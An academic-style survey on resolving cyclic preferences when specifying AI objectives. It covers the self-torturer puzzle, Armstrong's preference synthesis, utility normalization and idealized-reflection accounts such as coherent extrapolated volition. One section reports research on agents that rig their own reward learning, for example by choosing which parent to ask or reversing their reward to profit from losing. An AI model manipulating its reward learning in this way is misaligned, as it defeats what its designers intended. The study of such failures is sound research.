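Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes a man who ends up badly off through steps that each look attractive. He wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay where he is or receive $10,000 to go up one setting, but he may never go down. If he keeps accepting, he reaches settings so painful that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

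He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000, so his preferences form a cycle of 1001 options. The offers amount to pairwise elimination in ascending order, so he ends at 1000 if he always takes the setting he prefers. His starting point matters just as much. If he began at 1000 and could only switch to 0, he would end at 0 with the same preferences and without the money.

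Quinn proposes that the self-torturer choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he chooses 300, he will still prefer 301 when he gets there, but Quinn holds that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts" still binds him. The plan determines where he stops without showing that 300 is better than 290 or 310. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the best advice may be to pick a setting more or less at random from an acceptable range.

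White objects that this solution doesn't adequately explain the mistake of someone who never makes a plan. If the man assumes that he will stop in time and ends up at 1000, he has clearly gone wrong without breaking any plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the mistake in his whole pattern of choices. His goal of a relatively pain-free life is vague, so taking every step defeats it even though no single step does. White instead judges his choices by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

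If a designer built the plan into an objective by giving setting 300 the highest score, the system would also refuse 301 in a one-off choice between the two, where the extra $10,000 adds no noticeable pain and no further offers will follow. White, like Tenenbaum and Raffman, thinks that taking the money is reasonable in that case. The reason to stop at 300 comes from the series of offers, which a fixed score for each setting cannot reflect.

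### When the learning system picks the questions

An agent can also choose the questions itself, whereas in the cases so far a questionnaire or someone with an agenda set their order. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor brings 1 by the doctor's. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

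A person with cyclic judgments puts a learning system in the same position. Suppose the system can predict her three answers and uses the procedure that rejects the last judgment. If B is the easiest world to bring about, the system gets the most reward by asking her to compare A with B last. It doesn't have to deceive her or change any of her answers.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions a learning process should meet. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is, so the agent's actions can only uncover those facts. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.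 For example, if the mother and father are certain to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

An agent can sometimes gain by changing its reward even when the learning process is unriggable. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that losing earns it. Either way, the reward has a one-half chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what its designers meant.

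They also trained agents on a small grid that contained the two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight there would have earned 9.9, but the learning process gave full weight to the banker's reward only after she had answered.
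- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own undecided standard and −0.1 by the correct one, when 0.9 was available.
- When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that asked the mother earned 5.0.

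Their remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said under some default course of events. An agent that has to maximize "the reward that would have been written in this envelope if we had not turned you on" gains nothing by writing in the envelope itself. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so the agent no longer had a choice, but the designers had still chosen the mother over the father. Similarly, a designer could define the objective by the answers a person would give if asked about the worlds in alphabetical order. The system could no longer rig the result, but which comparison was dropped would depend on the alphabet. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

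### Adaptive questions in current practice

Learning systems already pick questions in *active learning*, where earlier answers determine which pair people see next. The usual aim is to save human effort. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes one such scheme, which draws one response from those the system currently tends to give and pairs it with another at random. With m possible responses, the chance of asking about a and b is

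(π(a) + π(b)) / (m − 1),

where π(a) is the probability that the system gives response a.

In the running example, this scheme can cycle. If the system always chooses B, people compare B with A and with A+, but never A with A+. Fitting scores to those two comparisons puts A first. Once the system always chooses A, nobody compares A+ with B, and A+ comes first. Once it always chooses A+, nobody compares A with B, and B comes first again. The cycle continues as long as each round of training uses only the latest answers. Keeping old answers makes each round count for less, but the scores then depend on what the system happened to choose in the past. This is because, as Pukdee and colleagues showed, training gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often.

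Asking some questions at random prevents the system from ignoring a pair forever. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, warn that choosing pairs based on earlier answers can bias the estimates, and cite a concern from educational testing that this practice inflates reliability scores. They use random exploration to guarantee that their estimates converge. But their model assumes every item has a true score, so the guarantee doesn't determine which ranking a cycle should produce.

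The benefit of adaptive questions also depends on how the answers are analyzed. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found that adaptive questions clearly beat uniformly random ones in every scenario when combined with pairwise logistic regression. In the discrete setting, several established methods for picking informative questions did poorly with a joint Bradley–Terry fit. Pairwise regression kept a sizable advantage even where the Bradley–Terry model was correct, so inconsistent preferences cannot fully explain that advantage.

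*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that selecting questions can also expose errors when language models judge in place of people, because the models' departures from human preferences may cancel out over the normal mix of comparisons but not over the selected one. The wording of questions also affects the result. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one change of wording led to reward functions that produced near-optimal behaviour more often, while another had mixed results. A system that controls both the order and the wording of questions can therefore affect what it learns in two ways.

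### Which remedies work

Question order can matter because a procedure can produce different results from the same answers, or because an earlier question can change a later answer, much as the order in which a person reflects can change her conclusions. To test whether answers change, researchers can give different people different orders, or ask the same person again in a new order after a gap. If the answers shift with the order, the cycle may come from the questionnaire. If they stay the same, the test has confirmed the cycle, which still has to be resolved.

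Asking about every pair ensures that no cycle is missed because a question was skipped. This takes 45 questions for ten options, but 500,500 for the self-torturer's settings. Even with all the answers, a procedure that rejects the last judgment still depends on the order, so the designer also needs a rule that processes the answers together, such as least squares. That removes the effect of processing order, but the designer's choice of rule now determines which comparison to drop. One such rule, which voting theorists call *ranked pairs*, accepts judgments from strongest to weakest and rejects any that contradict those already accepted. In the running example, it gives the same result as dropping the weakest judgment, with A first. The order still matters, but it follows a stated principle that people can dispute.

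Asking the questions in random order stops anyone from steering the result, provided the system cannot repeat the draw or stop early, but the result is just as arbitrary. With firm judgments, each world has a one-in-three chance of winning an elimination. With the split answers of the running example, A wins 40.5% of the time, B 38% and A+ 21.5%. A designer who runs the procedure once sees a single winner and cannot tell from it that another draw could have produced a different one.

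Once people have compared every pair, a computer can run the elimination in many orders without asking them anything more. Ten options have 1,814,400 possible orders, so running a random sample is more practical than running them all. The designer can then report how often each option wins and which judgments each result overrules. The order still affects the result, but the people choosing the objective can see what they still have to decide. The runs can also show that a cycle does not affect which option wins, because an option that beats all the others wins in every order.

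## Armstrong's procedure for synthesising one person's preferences

Repair rules use a person's comparisons, and sometimes their strength, but not what she thinks of them. She might wish she cared more about strangers, for example, or consider one of her reactions a prejudice. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for combining all of a person's preferences, including her preferences about her preferences, into one utility function. He gave the plan a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

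### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because behaviour alone cannot reveal them. Someone who always loses at chess could be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a proof that an observer cannot infer what people want without assuming something about how rational they are.

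Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that a person makes within one limited mental model of a situation. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema may prefer to take a friend, and her mental model contains little besides the film, herself and the friend. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about it.

People have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the procedure asks *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short questions about imagined situations. A long series of questions could create preferences that the person never had. But even a short question can set off a long chain of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of ten firefighters who could save a relic from the Notre-Dame fire, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Armstrong calls an answer composite if the person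 has to reason through several partial preferences to reach it, and distinguishes such answers from simple ones. In the running example, "Is A better than B?" is a one-step question, while Parfit's argument takes more than one step because it goes from A to B by way of A+.

Machine learning then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The procedure puts these extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them, can change the weights.

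Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will settle most conflicts, because few preferences are exactly opposed. An altruist with murderous urges could satisfy both preferences by doing charity work and playing violent online games. The running example does not allow such a combination, because the only options are A, A+ and B.

### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong doesn't believe that people have utility functions, but he wants to build one because it would be stable if an agent could modify itself. In the interview he imagines someone who trades a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, and the cherry pie for a maple pie. If she would also trade the maple pie for the mousse, she will eventually notice the loop and stop, but the dessert she ends up with depends on the one she started with. People who could edit their own minds would face similar pressure to remove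 their inconsistencies, and accidents such as where they started would shape the result. He would rather choose a utility function deliberately at the start. Like the money pump, this argument gives a reason to have some consistent ranking but doesn't show which ranking to choose.

Armstrong also points out that a utility function can be as complicated as necessary, in response to the worry that it is too simple to represent what people value. His utility functions are defined over whole histories of the world, so they can represent someone who wants her choices to depend on the order in which she encounters the options. A designer could use this to split A+ in two and keep all three judgments, with the drawbacks described earlier.

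### A cycle inside one partial preference

To work out the details, Armstrong wrote a series of toy models. An early one represents each partial preference as a *preorder*, a transitive "at least as good as" relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. He thought cycles within a single partial preference would be rare but possible, as when someone thinks Australia's cities get nicer going clockwise around the coast.

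The model treats two options as equivalent if each is at least as good as the other, and gives equivalent options the same utility. Writing ≽ for "at least as good as", the running example becomes

A+ ≽ A, B ≽ A+, A ≽ B.

Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. B ≽ A+ also holds, so A+ and B are equivalent. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. All three worlds therefore fall into one equivalence class and get the same utility, so the objective retains none of the judgments.

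Armstrong's model uses a preorder, which can represent a cycle of preferences only as a set of ties. In a preorder, one option is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse is false. In a cycle, transitivity makes the reverse true for every pair, so no strict preference remains. When a reader asked how the model would handle a cycle of three strict preferences, Armstrong replied that a preorder cannot contain them.

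Collapsing a cycle avoids favouring any option in it, and options outside the cycle keep their places. If all three worlds are better than some world of misery, they remain so. But collapsing a long cycle can produce an absurd result. In the chain of eleven pains, one judgment that mosquito bites are better than agony closes the loop, so the model scores agony and mosquito bites equally. It also gives all 1001 settings of the self-torturer's device the same score. This happens however weak or strong the judgment that closes the loop is, because a preorder doesn't record strengths.

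Armstrong has marked this model as obsolete. *Toy model piece #4* explains that preorders allow too many structures and that turning them into utilities takes complicated mathematics. In the replacement, a partial preference is a rule that matches each world it covers with a worse one, such as "the same world with one person fewer", and never matches two worlds with the same worse world. Applying the rule repeatedly produces either a chain or a cycle. Each step along a chain lowers utility by the same amount. The steps around a cycle are also equal, but they must add up to zero, so each step is worth nothing and the options still tie.

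The new model makes it less likely that the three worlds belong to one partial preference, because its rule is supposed to express a single key difference between worlds. "Remove the extra people" turns A+ into A, but it doesn't turn B into A+ or A into B. The three judgments are more naturally treated as three partial preferences, each with its own reason, and Armstrong handles conflicts between partial preferences differently from conflicts within one.

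### A conflict between several preferences

Armstrong originally planned to put all the partial preferences on a common scale and add them. *Toy model piece #5* shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. The letters here are options, not the worlds of the running example. Each preference adds half a point to the better option and subtracts half a point from the worse one. A has two wins, so it scores 1. B has three wins and a loss, so it also scores 1, even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also prefers B to another option, F, then B overtakes A.

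Armstrong's remedy is to choose the utilities U that minimize what he calls energy. When each partial preference compares only two options, the energy is

Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])²,

where wᵢ is the weight of preference i. This resembles HodgeRank, which also minimizes squared gaps, but here the weight has two jobs. It sets how far apart the two options should be, and it also determines how much an error on that pair counts. Armstrong thinks that the two usually go together in people: someone who only slightly prefers one option doesn't much mind if the order comes out wrong. In his example, the formula puts A two thirds of a point above B.

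With log-odds as the weights, the running example comes out differently under each treatment:

| Treatment of the cycle | Ranking, best first | Judgments dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One partial preference, collapsed | Three-way tie | All three |
| Three partial preferences, added | B, A, A+ | A+ over A, A over B |
| Three partial preferences, least energy | A, B, A+ | A+ over A |

Minimizing energy puts A only 0.012 above B, and B 1.33 above A+. With three judgments in a loop, the formula keeps a judgment's direction only if its weight exceeds the geometric mean of the other two (the square root of their product). The weight for A over B is 0.85, just above √(0.41 × 1.73), which is about 0.84. If 69% of people instead of 70% preferred A to B, B would come first.

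The objective therefore drops either one judgment or all three, depending on whether the judgments belong to one mental model or several. Armstrong considers finding people's mental models the most important part of the project and expects it to need neuroscience. Until someone can find these models, the designer has to decide how many partial preferences a cycle contains.

### Putting preferences on a common scale

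Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, so utilities have no natural unit. A designer therefore has to choose a scale for each utility function before adding them together. Armstrong has used *min–max normalization*, which sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and *mean–max normalization*, which sets the average outcome to 0 and the best to 1.

This choice can determine which concern prevails. Suppose a million people live in A, and someone gives total wellbeing a weight of 40% and average wellbeing a weight of 60%. With the earlier figures, the totals for A, A+ and B are 100, 150 and 160 million, and the averages are 100, 75 and 80.

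| Score | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, min–max | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Average wellbeing, min–max | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, min–max | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Weighted sum, mean–max | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.20 |

With the same weights, min–max normalization ranks A first and mean–max ranks B first. Two of the three worlds have totals near the maximum, so the mean total is close to the highest. Mean–max scales this small gap to one unit, which makes total wellbeing count for more. Without normalization, the totals differ by millions and the averages by at most 25, so total wellbeing alone determines the ranking, which is B, A+, A.

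Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the winner. With equal weights and min–max normalisation, B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.50. Now add a village of 10,000 people, all as well off as those in A. The village has the lowest total wellbeing of the three, so its total becomes the new zero, which raises A's score for total wellbeing from 0 to 0.62. A then wins with 0.81 to B's 0.60, while the village scores 0.50.

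Armstrong says in the Future of Life Institute interview that he has not found a normalization with all the properties he wants. He preferred mean–max then, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises the problem that the "average" in mean–max is the result of acting at random, which is not well defined. Mean–max can also give one preference much more influence than another of equal weight. *Toy model piece #2* compares a preference for a single world over all others with a preference against a single world. With a hundred worlds, the favoured world scores about 1 above the rest, while the disfavoured one scores 100 below. Armstrong finds this acceptable because avoiding one world still leaves 99 to choose from, whereas insisting on one rules out all the others.

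The normalized scores can also be combined in ways other than addition. Armstrong suggests a smoothed version of the minimum for preferences about one's own identity, which he considers more fragile than preferences about the world. A plain minimum of the two min–max scores above would put B first, since A has the lowest total and A+ the lowest average. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* proposes choosing how to combine the scores by copying how people actually trade off their preferences. That is reasonable when people make these trade-offs consistently, but the cycle in the running example consists of inconsistent ones.

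### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot's initial utility function rewards it for using the right bins, but also assigns odd values to objects on the conveyor belt. Its meta-preference that only the bins should matter is strong enough to reduce the weights of the belt preferences to zero. Its meta-preference that eggs and cubes should be treated alike moves their weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

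A meta-preference could resolve the running example in the same way. Suppose the person thinks she ought not to count extra people as an improvement, and this meta-preference has a weight of 0.5. It cancels her preference for A+ over A, which has a weight of only 0.41. The other two judgments then fit together exactly, and A comes first. The objective still drops a comparison, but for a reason she accepts.

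Weaker meta-preferences can have strange effects. Suppose she instead endorses her preference for A+ over A, raising its weight by 0.2 to 0.61. Minimizing energy now puts B first, 0.26 above A, with A+ last. The formula still reverses the preference she endorsed, and it also reverses her preference for A over B, which her endorsement didn't concern. To keep A+ above A, the weight of the endorsed preference would have to exceed 1.21, about three times its original value.

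Meta-preferences can conflict too, so Armstrong arranges them in levels, where each meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels. Higher levels don't automatically override lower ones. For example, a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule love for a particular person. The arrangement fails for preferences that refer to themselves, such as "give less weight to all simple meta-preferences". Armstrong also expects most people to reject any values a machine presents as theirs, simply because a machine produced them, and he has no way to include that reaction in the synthesis.

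### Armstrong's population ethics example

Armstrong applied an earlier version of the procedure to population ethics in *Synthesising divergent preferences*. He imagines someone who vaguely favours total wellbeing, cares about equality, likes simple theories and remembers many good and bad situations from history and fiction. An AI predicts that she would accept the mere addition argument but recoil from the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

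Armstrong combines her preferences in a weighted sum instead of making her choose between them. Total wellbeing gets some extra weight because she finds the mere addition argument persuasive. Equality keeps its own weight, and a third utility function summarises her remembered examples, mostly by giving priority to people who are worse off. The sum favours worlds that do fairly well by all three standards and rules out those that do superbly by one and terribly by the others.

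Of A, A+ and B, B has the highest total wellbeing and, like A, no inequality. This method therefore keeps her preference for A over B only if the examples favour A strongly enough to outweigh the difference in totals.

Armstrong admits that he chose those two arguments somewhat arbitrarily, because they are well known to philosophers. The result also depends on whether the designer fixes the person's preferences before or after she hears an argument. Armstrong generally prefers to stay close to a person's present preferences, since long reflection could take her far from them, but here he lets her predicted response to an argument change her weights.

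### Objections to the agenda

One commenter agreed that AI systems need some formal way to combine preferences but doubted that the result should be a utility function. In the commenter's example, a designer wants a robot to accept correction and has a test that scores how the robot makes decisions. A utility function scores states of the world, so the designer has to translate the test, and a powerful system could exploit any mistake. Armstrong's general defence of utility functions is that they can express almost anything, while the alternatives he knows are incomplete or improvised. This addresses concerns about what utility functions can express, but not the risk of translation errors.

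Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to treating preferences as the basis of alignment. Armstrong avoids part of this objection because he doesn't assume that people behave as if they were maximizing a utility function. But his procedure still turns preferences into a function to maximize.

Another commenter asked how machine learning could extend a preference for "positive conscious experience" to every possible world. Applying it to an unfamiliar physical system would require knowing whether the system has a mind and what that mind feels, and nobody knows how to determine either. Armstrong replied that this belongs to an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He suggests using a concept's associations when the concept itself breaks down. For example, people who value "natural"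 products often assume that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas apply more widely. For consciousness, the same problem may recur, since its associations, such as having a brain or reporting pain, could fail to occur together in a new kind of mind.

Armstrong's scales raise similar concerns. A commenter on the population ethics example asked whether "best outcome" means the best that the person could bring about or the best that anyone could. Armstrong chose the first, and the commenter pointed out that two people with identical values would then get different utility functions if one were more capable. The scales also change over time as different outcomes become possible. Armstrong would therefore normalize once and keep the result, which the commenter thought people would almost certainly regret.

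### Do the free choices matter?

Armstrong knows that his procedure involves many arbitrary choices and hopes that most of them matter little. In the interview he compares an equal mix of total and average utilitarianism with a 45–55 mix. A powerful AI would create very different futures under the two mixes, but he argues that if one is acceptable, the other should be too. If a small change to the synthesis could cause a disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had failed.

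The running example partly supports Armstrong, because changing the normalization or a weight switches the winner between A and B, and everyone has a good life in both. But avoiding disaster is a much weaker aim than respecting people's comparisons. Someone who firmly prefers A to B will not be satisfied to learn that B is also acceptable. Armstrong mentions an argument that people should not lose much by having incoherent preferences, though he doesn't treat the question as settled.

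His main safeguard is to keep every preference, including strong and general ones such as "don't kill everyone". If the other preferences combine into something terrible, the strong, general ones should counteract them. In the case of the eleven pains, collapsing the cycle ranks agony equal to mosquito bites, but a separate strong preference against agony would break the tie when the procedure adds it.

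But the safeguard depends on how the preferences are scaled. One commenter imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of which contains a mistake that gives it an unexpected maximum of 1,000,000 in a world full of paperclips. A preference against killing everyone would lose to it even with a weight of 1,000. Min–max normalization would limit the damage if the designers knew the true maximum, but here they don't. Armstrong agreed that a soft minimum would be safer than a sum in this case. He still thought discarding preferences was a mistake, and called keeping them necessary but not sufficient.

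### Giving one preference priority over another

A designer can also let some preferences overrule others outright. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study how to add an authoritative new judgment, perhaps one that expresses a moral commitment, to a person's existing ranking. Their method always accepts the new judgment, then restores the comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, starting with those the person considers most important and leaving out any that would complete a cycle.

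Suppose she ranks the worlds B, A+, A from best to worst, and then accepts on principle that A is better than B. If she cares more about keeping B above A+ than about keeping A+ above A, the new ranking is A, B, A+. If she cares more about keeping A+ above A, it is A+, A, B. If she cares about both equally, the method drops both preferences, which leaves A above B and A+ without a rank.

Her endorsement of A+ over A added a weight of 0.2, which was too little to preserve that judgment. Giving the endorsement priority would guarantee that the judgment survived, however weakly she held it, but a principle she barely cares about could then overrule two firm convictions. Armstrong's method lets strong feelings outweigh a weak principle, but it also makes the outcome depend on small differences in weight.

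Haret and Wallner prove that any revision method satisfying their conditions behaves as if it followed a ranking of the comparisons. They aim to make revisions coherent and do not say which comparison should come first. Their method also needs the ranking to be free of cycles. Someone might put quality of life before equality, equality before extra good lives, and extra good lives before quality of life. Her priorities would form a second cycle, which she would have to break before using them to resolve the first.

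## Asking what people would prefer on reflection

A person whose priorities form a cycle cannot use them to break another cycle, but she might be able to after learning more or thinking longer. A designer could work out what she would prefer on reflection and build the objective from that. This approach, called idealization, is attractive because the choice of which comparison to drop rests on her own better judgment rather than on a formula or the order of questions in a questionnaire.

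Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap her tickets. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about the money she was losing, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. She would then drop her preference for Los Angeles over New York. But dropping any one of the three preferences would stop the losses, so something else about Francene has to explain why she drops that one.

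### Full-information accounts

The idea comes from a theory of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick stated a version in the nineteenth century, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it in the twentieth. As Norlin (1995) summarizes it, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives she could lead, and could vividly imagine those lives. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, doesn't really want what is in the glass. Telling him what it is corrects his choice without changing his aims. The theory is also meant to respect the intuition, described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals alien to her own.

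Better information can remove some cycles. If Thoma's tenant found out that the commute from the lake apartment was really two hours, she might come to prefer the garden apartment to it, and her preferences would then form a ranking. In the running example, though, everyone who compares A, A+ and B already knows how many people each world contains and how well off they are. Reflection could still help people imagine those lives better or think of new arguments, but it cannot correct a false belief about the worlds.

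### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want on reflection. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what someone would want after changes such as learning where the diamond is.

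Yudkowsky imagines people who know more, think faster, are "more the people we wished we were" and have grown up further together. The third change lets a person's ideals overrule her urges, much as Armstrong's meta-preferences can. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Under the fourth change, the AI should predict how people would develop by living and arguing with one another, rather than how each would develop alone.

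Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when the extrapolation could come out in several ways, for example if chance events could lead someone to any of three rankings of the worlds. *Muddle* is high when the person's wishes contradict one another, as they would if she still made all three judgments after every improvement. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now, and it is high if she would end up choosing B for reasons she couldn't follow today.

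The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which requires strong and clear agreement among many people without strong opposition. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the percentages in the running example couldn't settle the matter by themselves. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated selves strongly opposed B but were split between A and A+, the AI might rule out B without choosing between the other two.

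Where the extrapolations diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep humanity's options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down. If a cycle survives extrapolation, the procedure gives no ranking yet, so a designer who needs scores for A, A+ and B can't get them from it.

Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation and its rules as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could replace. Later in the same essay he has doubts about his rules on agreement, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove if people first have to compromise on removing it. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim in terms of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her principles and particular judgments until they fit together.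 The AI would consider all the equilibria that humanity might reach and look for what has the most coherent support among them.

Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people who extrapolate one another's wishes. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict each other badly and like to interfere for someone else's good. By this standard, a designer who has shown a person all three judgments and heard her stand by them should not claim to know which one she would really give up. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI needs different precautions, because an AI that grants Fred a disastrous wish when he angrily tells it to stop arguing has not helped him.

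### Two routes from the same facts

Suppose that two women make all three judgments about A, A+ and B. They know the same facts, and both reason carefully.

The first starts from total wellbeing, which ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, so she looks for a reason to distrust her preference for A over B. She decides it came from asking herself which world she would rather live in, so she gives it up and ranks the worlds B, A+, A.

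The second starts from the claims of the people who already exist in A. They lose nothing when others join them, so she still thinks A+ is better than A. But in B each of them drops from 100 to 80, and she believes they don't owe this sacrifice to people who would otherwise never have lived. She decides that she had cared too much about equality for its own sake, so she gives up "B over A+" and keeps "A over B". Her ranking is A+, A, B.

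Each can explain why she dropped the judgment she did, but one ranks B first and the other ranks it last. The second woman's conclusion also depends on when she reflects. Once the extra people exist, they have claims of their own, and moving from A+ to B would raise them from 50 to 80. Reflection here changes a person's inclinations themselves, whereas in List's procedure they stay fixed and the order of questions determines which one she has to reject.

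### Whether one adviser can see every side

Full-information accounts face a similar difficulty. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asks how an adviser could learn what all of a person's possible lives are like. Descriptions may not be enough, because people learn some things only by experience. If the adviser lives one life after another, she remembers the earlier ones during the later ones, so the order may affect her verdict. She can't experience some lives this way at all. An Amish person's experience, for example, may depend on not knowing what the outside world offers, and an adviser who remembers city life can't reproduce that ignorance. Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But it is unclear how anyone would react to so many conflicting memories at once, or why that reaction should have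 any authority.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that appreciating a life requires the character of someone suited to living it. A shy adviser may not understand the appeal of a life full of parties, or a gregarious one the appeal of solitude. One adviser can't be both, so her own character will bias her advice.

In the tenant's cycle, the order of experiences could matter a lot. If she tried each apartment for a year and then ranked them by whatever bothered her in the last one, her ranking could depend on which apartment she tried last.

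| Apartment tried last | What she now cares about | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall | View | Lake, garden, brick wall |
| Lake | Commute | Garden, brick wall, lake |
| Garden | Size | Brick wall, lake, garden |

She has had the same three experiences in every case, and the cycle is always gone, but any of the apartments can rank first. The tenant can at least live in all three. Full-information accounts are about one person's good, and extending them to the three worlds creates a further problem. The extra people in A+ don't exist in A, so they have no experience of A for an adviser to sample.

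One reply is to have several advisers with different characters debate and vote. This removes the need to fit every perspective into one mind, but the advisers need a voting rule. If the three versions of the tenant vote on the apartments in pairs, each preference in her original cycle wins by two votes to one.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser would have authority over the person she advises. Beaulieu (1997) explains that, for Rosati, full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are part of her motivations, so the adviser can take them into account. That answers the objection for someone whose ideals are clear. The two women in the running example have a different problem, because someone can admire both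 equality and loyalty to existing people, and Beaulieu's reply doesn't determine which ideal should take priority.

### Choosing a procedure for reflection

Carlsmith argues that no single way of reflecting has a special claim to be the right one. He assumes that people's values are a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs, not a utility function stored in their heads that reflection could leave alone while improving only their choice of means. The view he criticizes defines what people value as whatever the reflection procedure produces, so the choice of procedure needs a justification, and he considers three.

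A designer could look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, such as giving her all the facts. But if the facts she has now don't settle which of two basic values should take priority, the remaining facts may not either. She would also have to become a very different creature to take them all in. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines but can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith understands. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and it's not obvious that he is mistaken.

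The designer could instead use whichever procedure the person already favours. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about the worlds, perhaps trusting simple principles on some days and vivid examples on others. Carlsmith compares this to a group that cannot agree on a voting method and tries to settle it by voting. Her favourite procedure could also be bad. If she learned that it would make her abandon something she cherishes, she might reasonably blame the procedure.

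Using the procedure that she would favour *after* reflection is circular, because it doesn't specify how she should reflect to begin with. Her approval of a procedure once it is over is also weak evidence that the procedure was good. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. Its readers may come to believe that it helped them see the truth. Likewise, each of the two women who reflected on A, A+ and B would probably approve of the procedure she followed.

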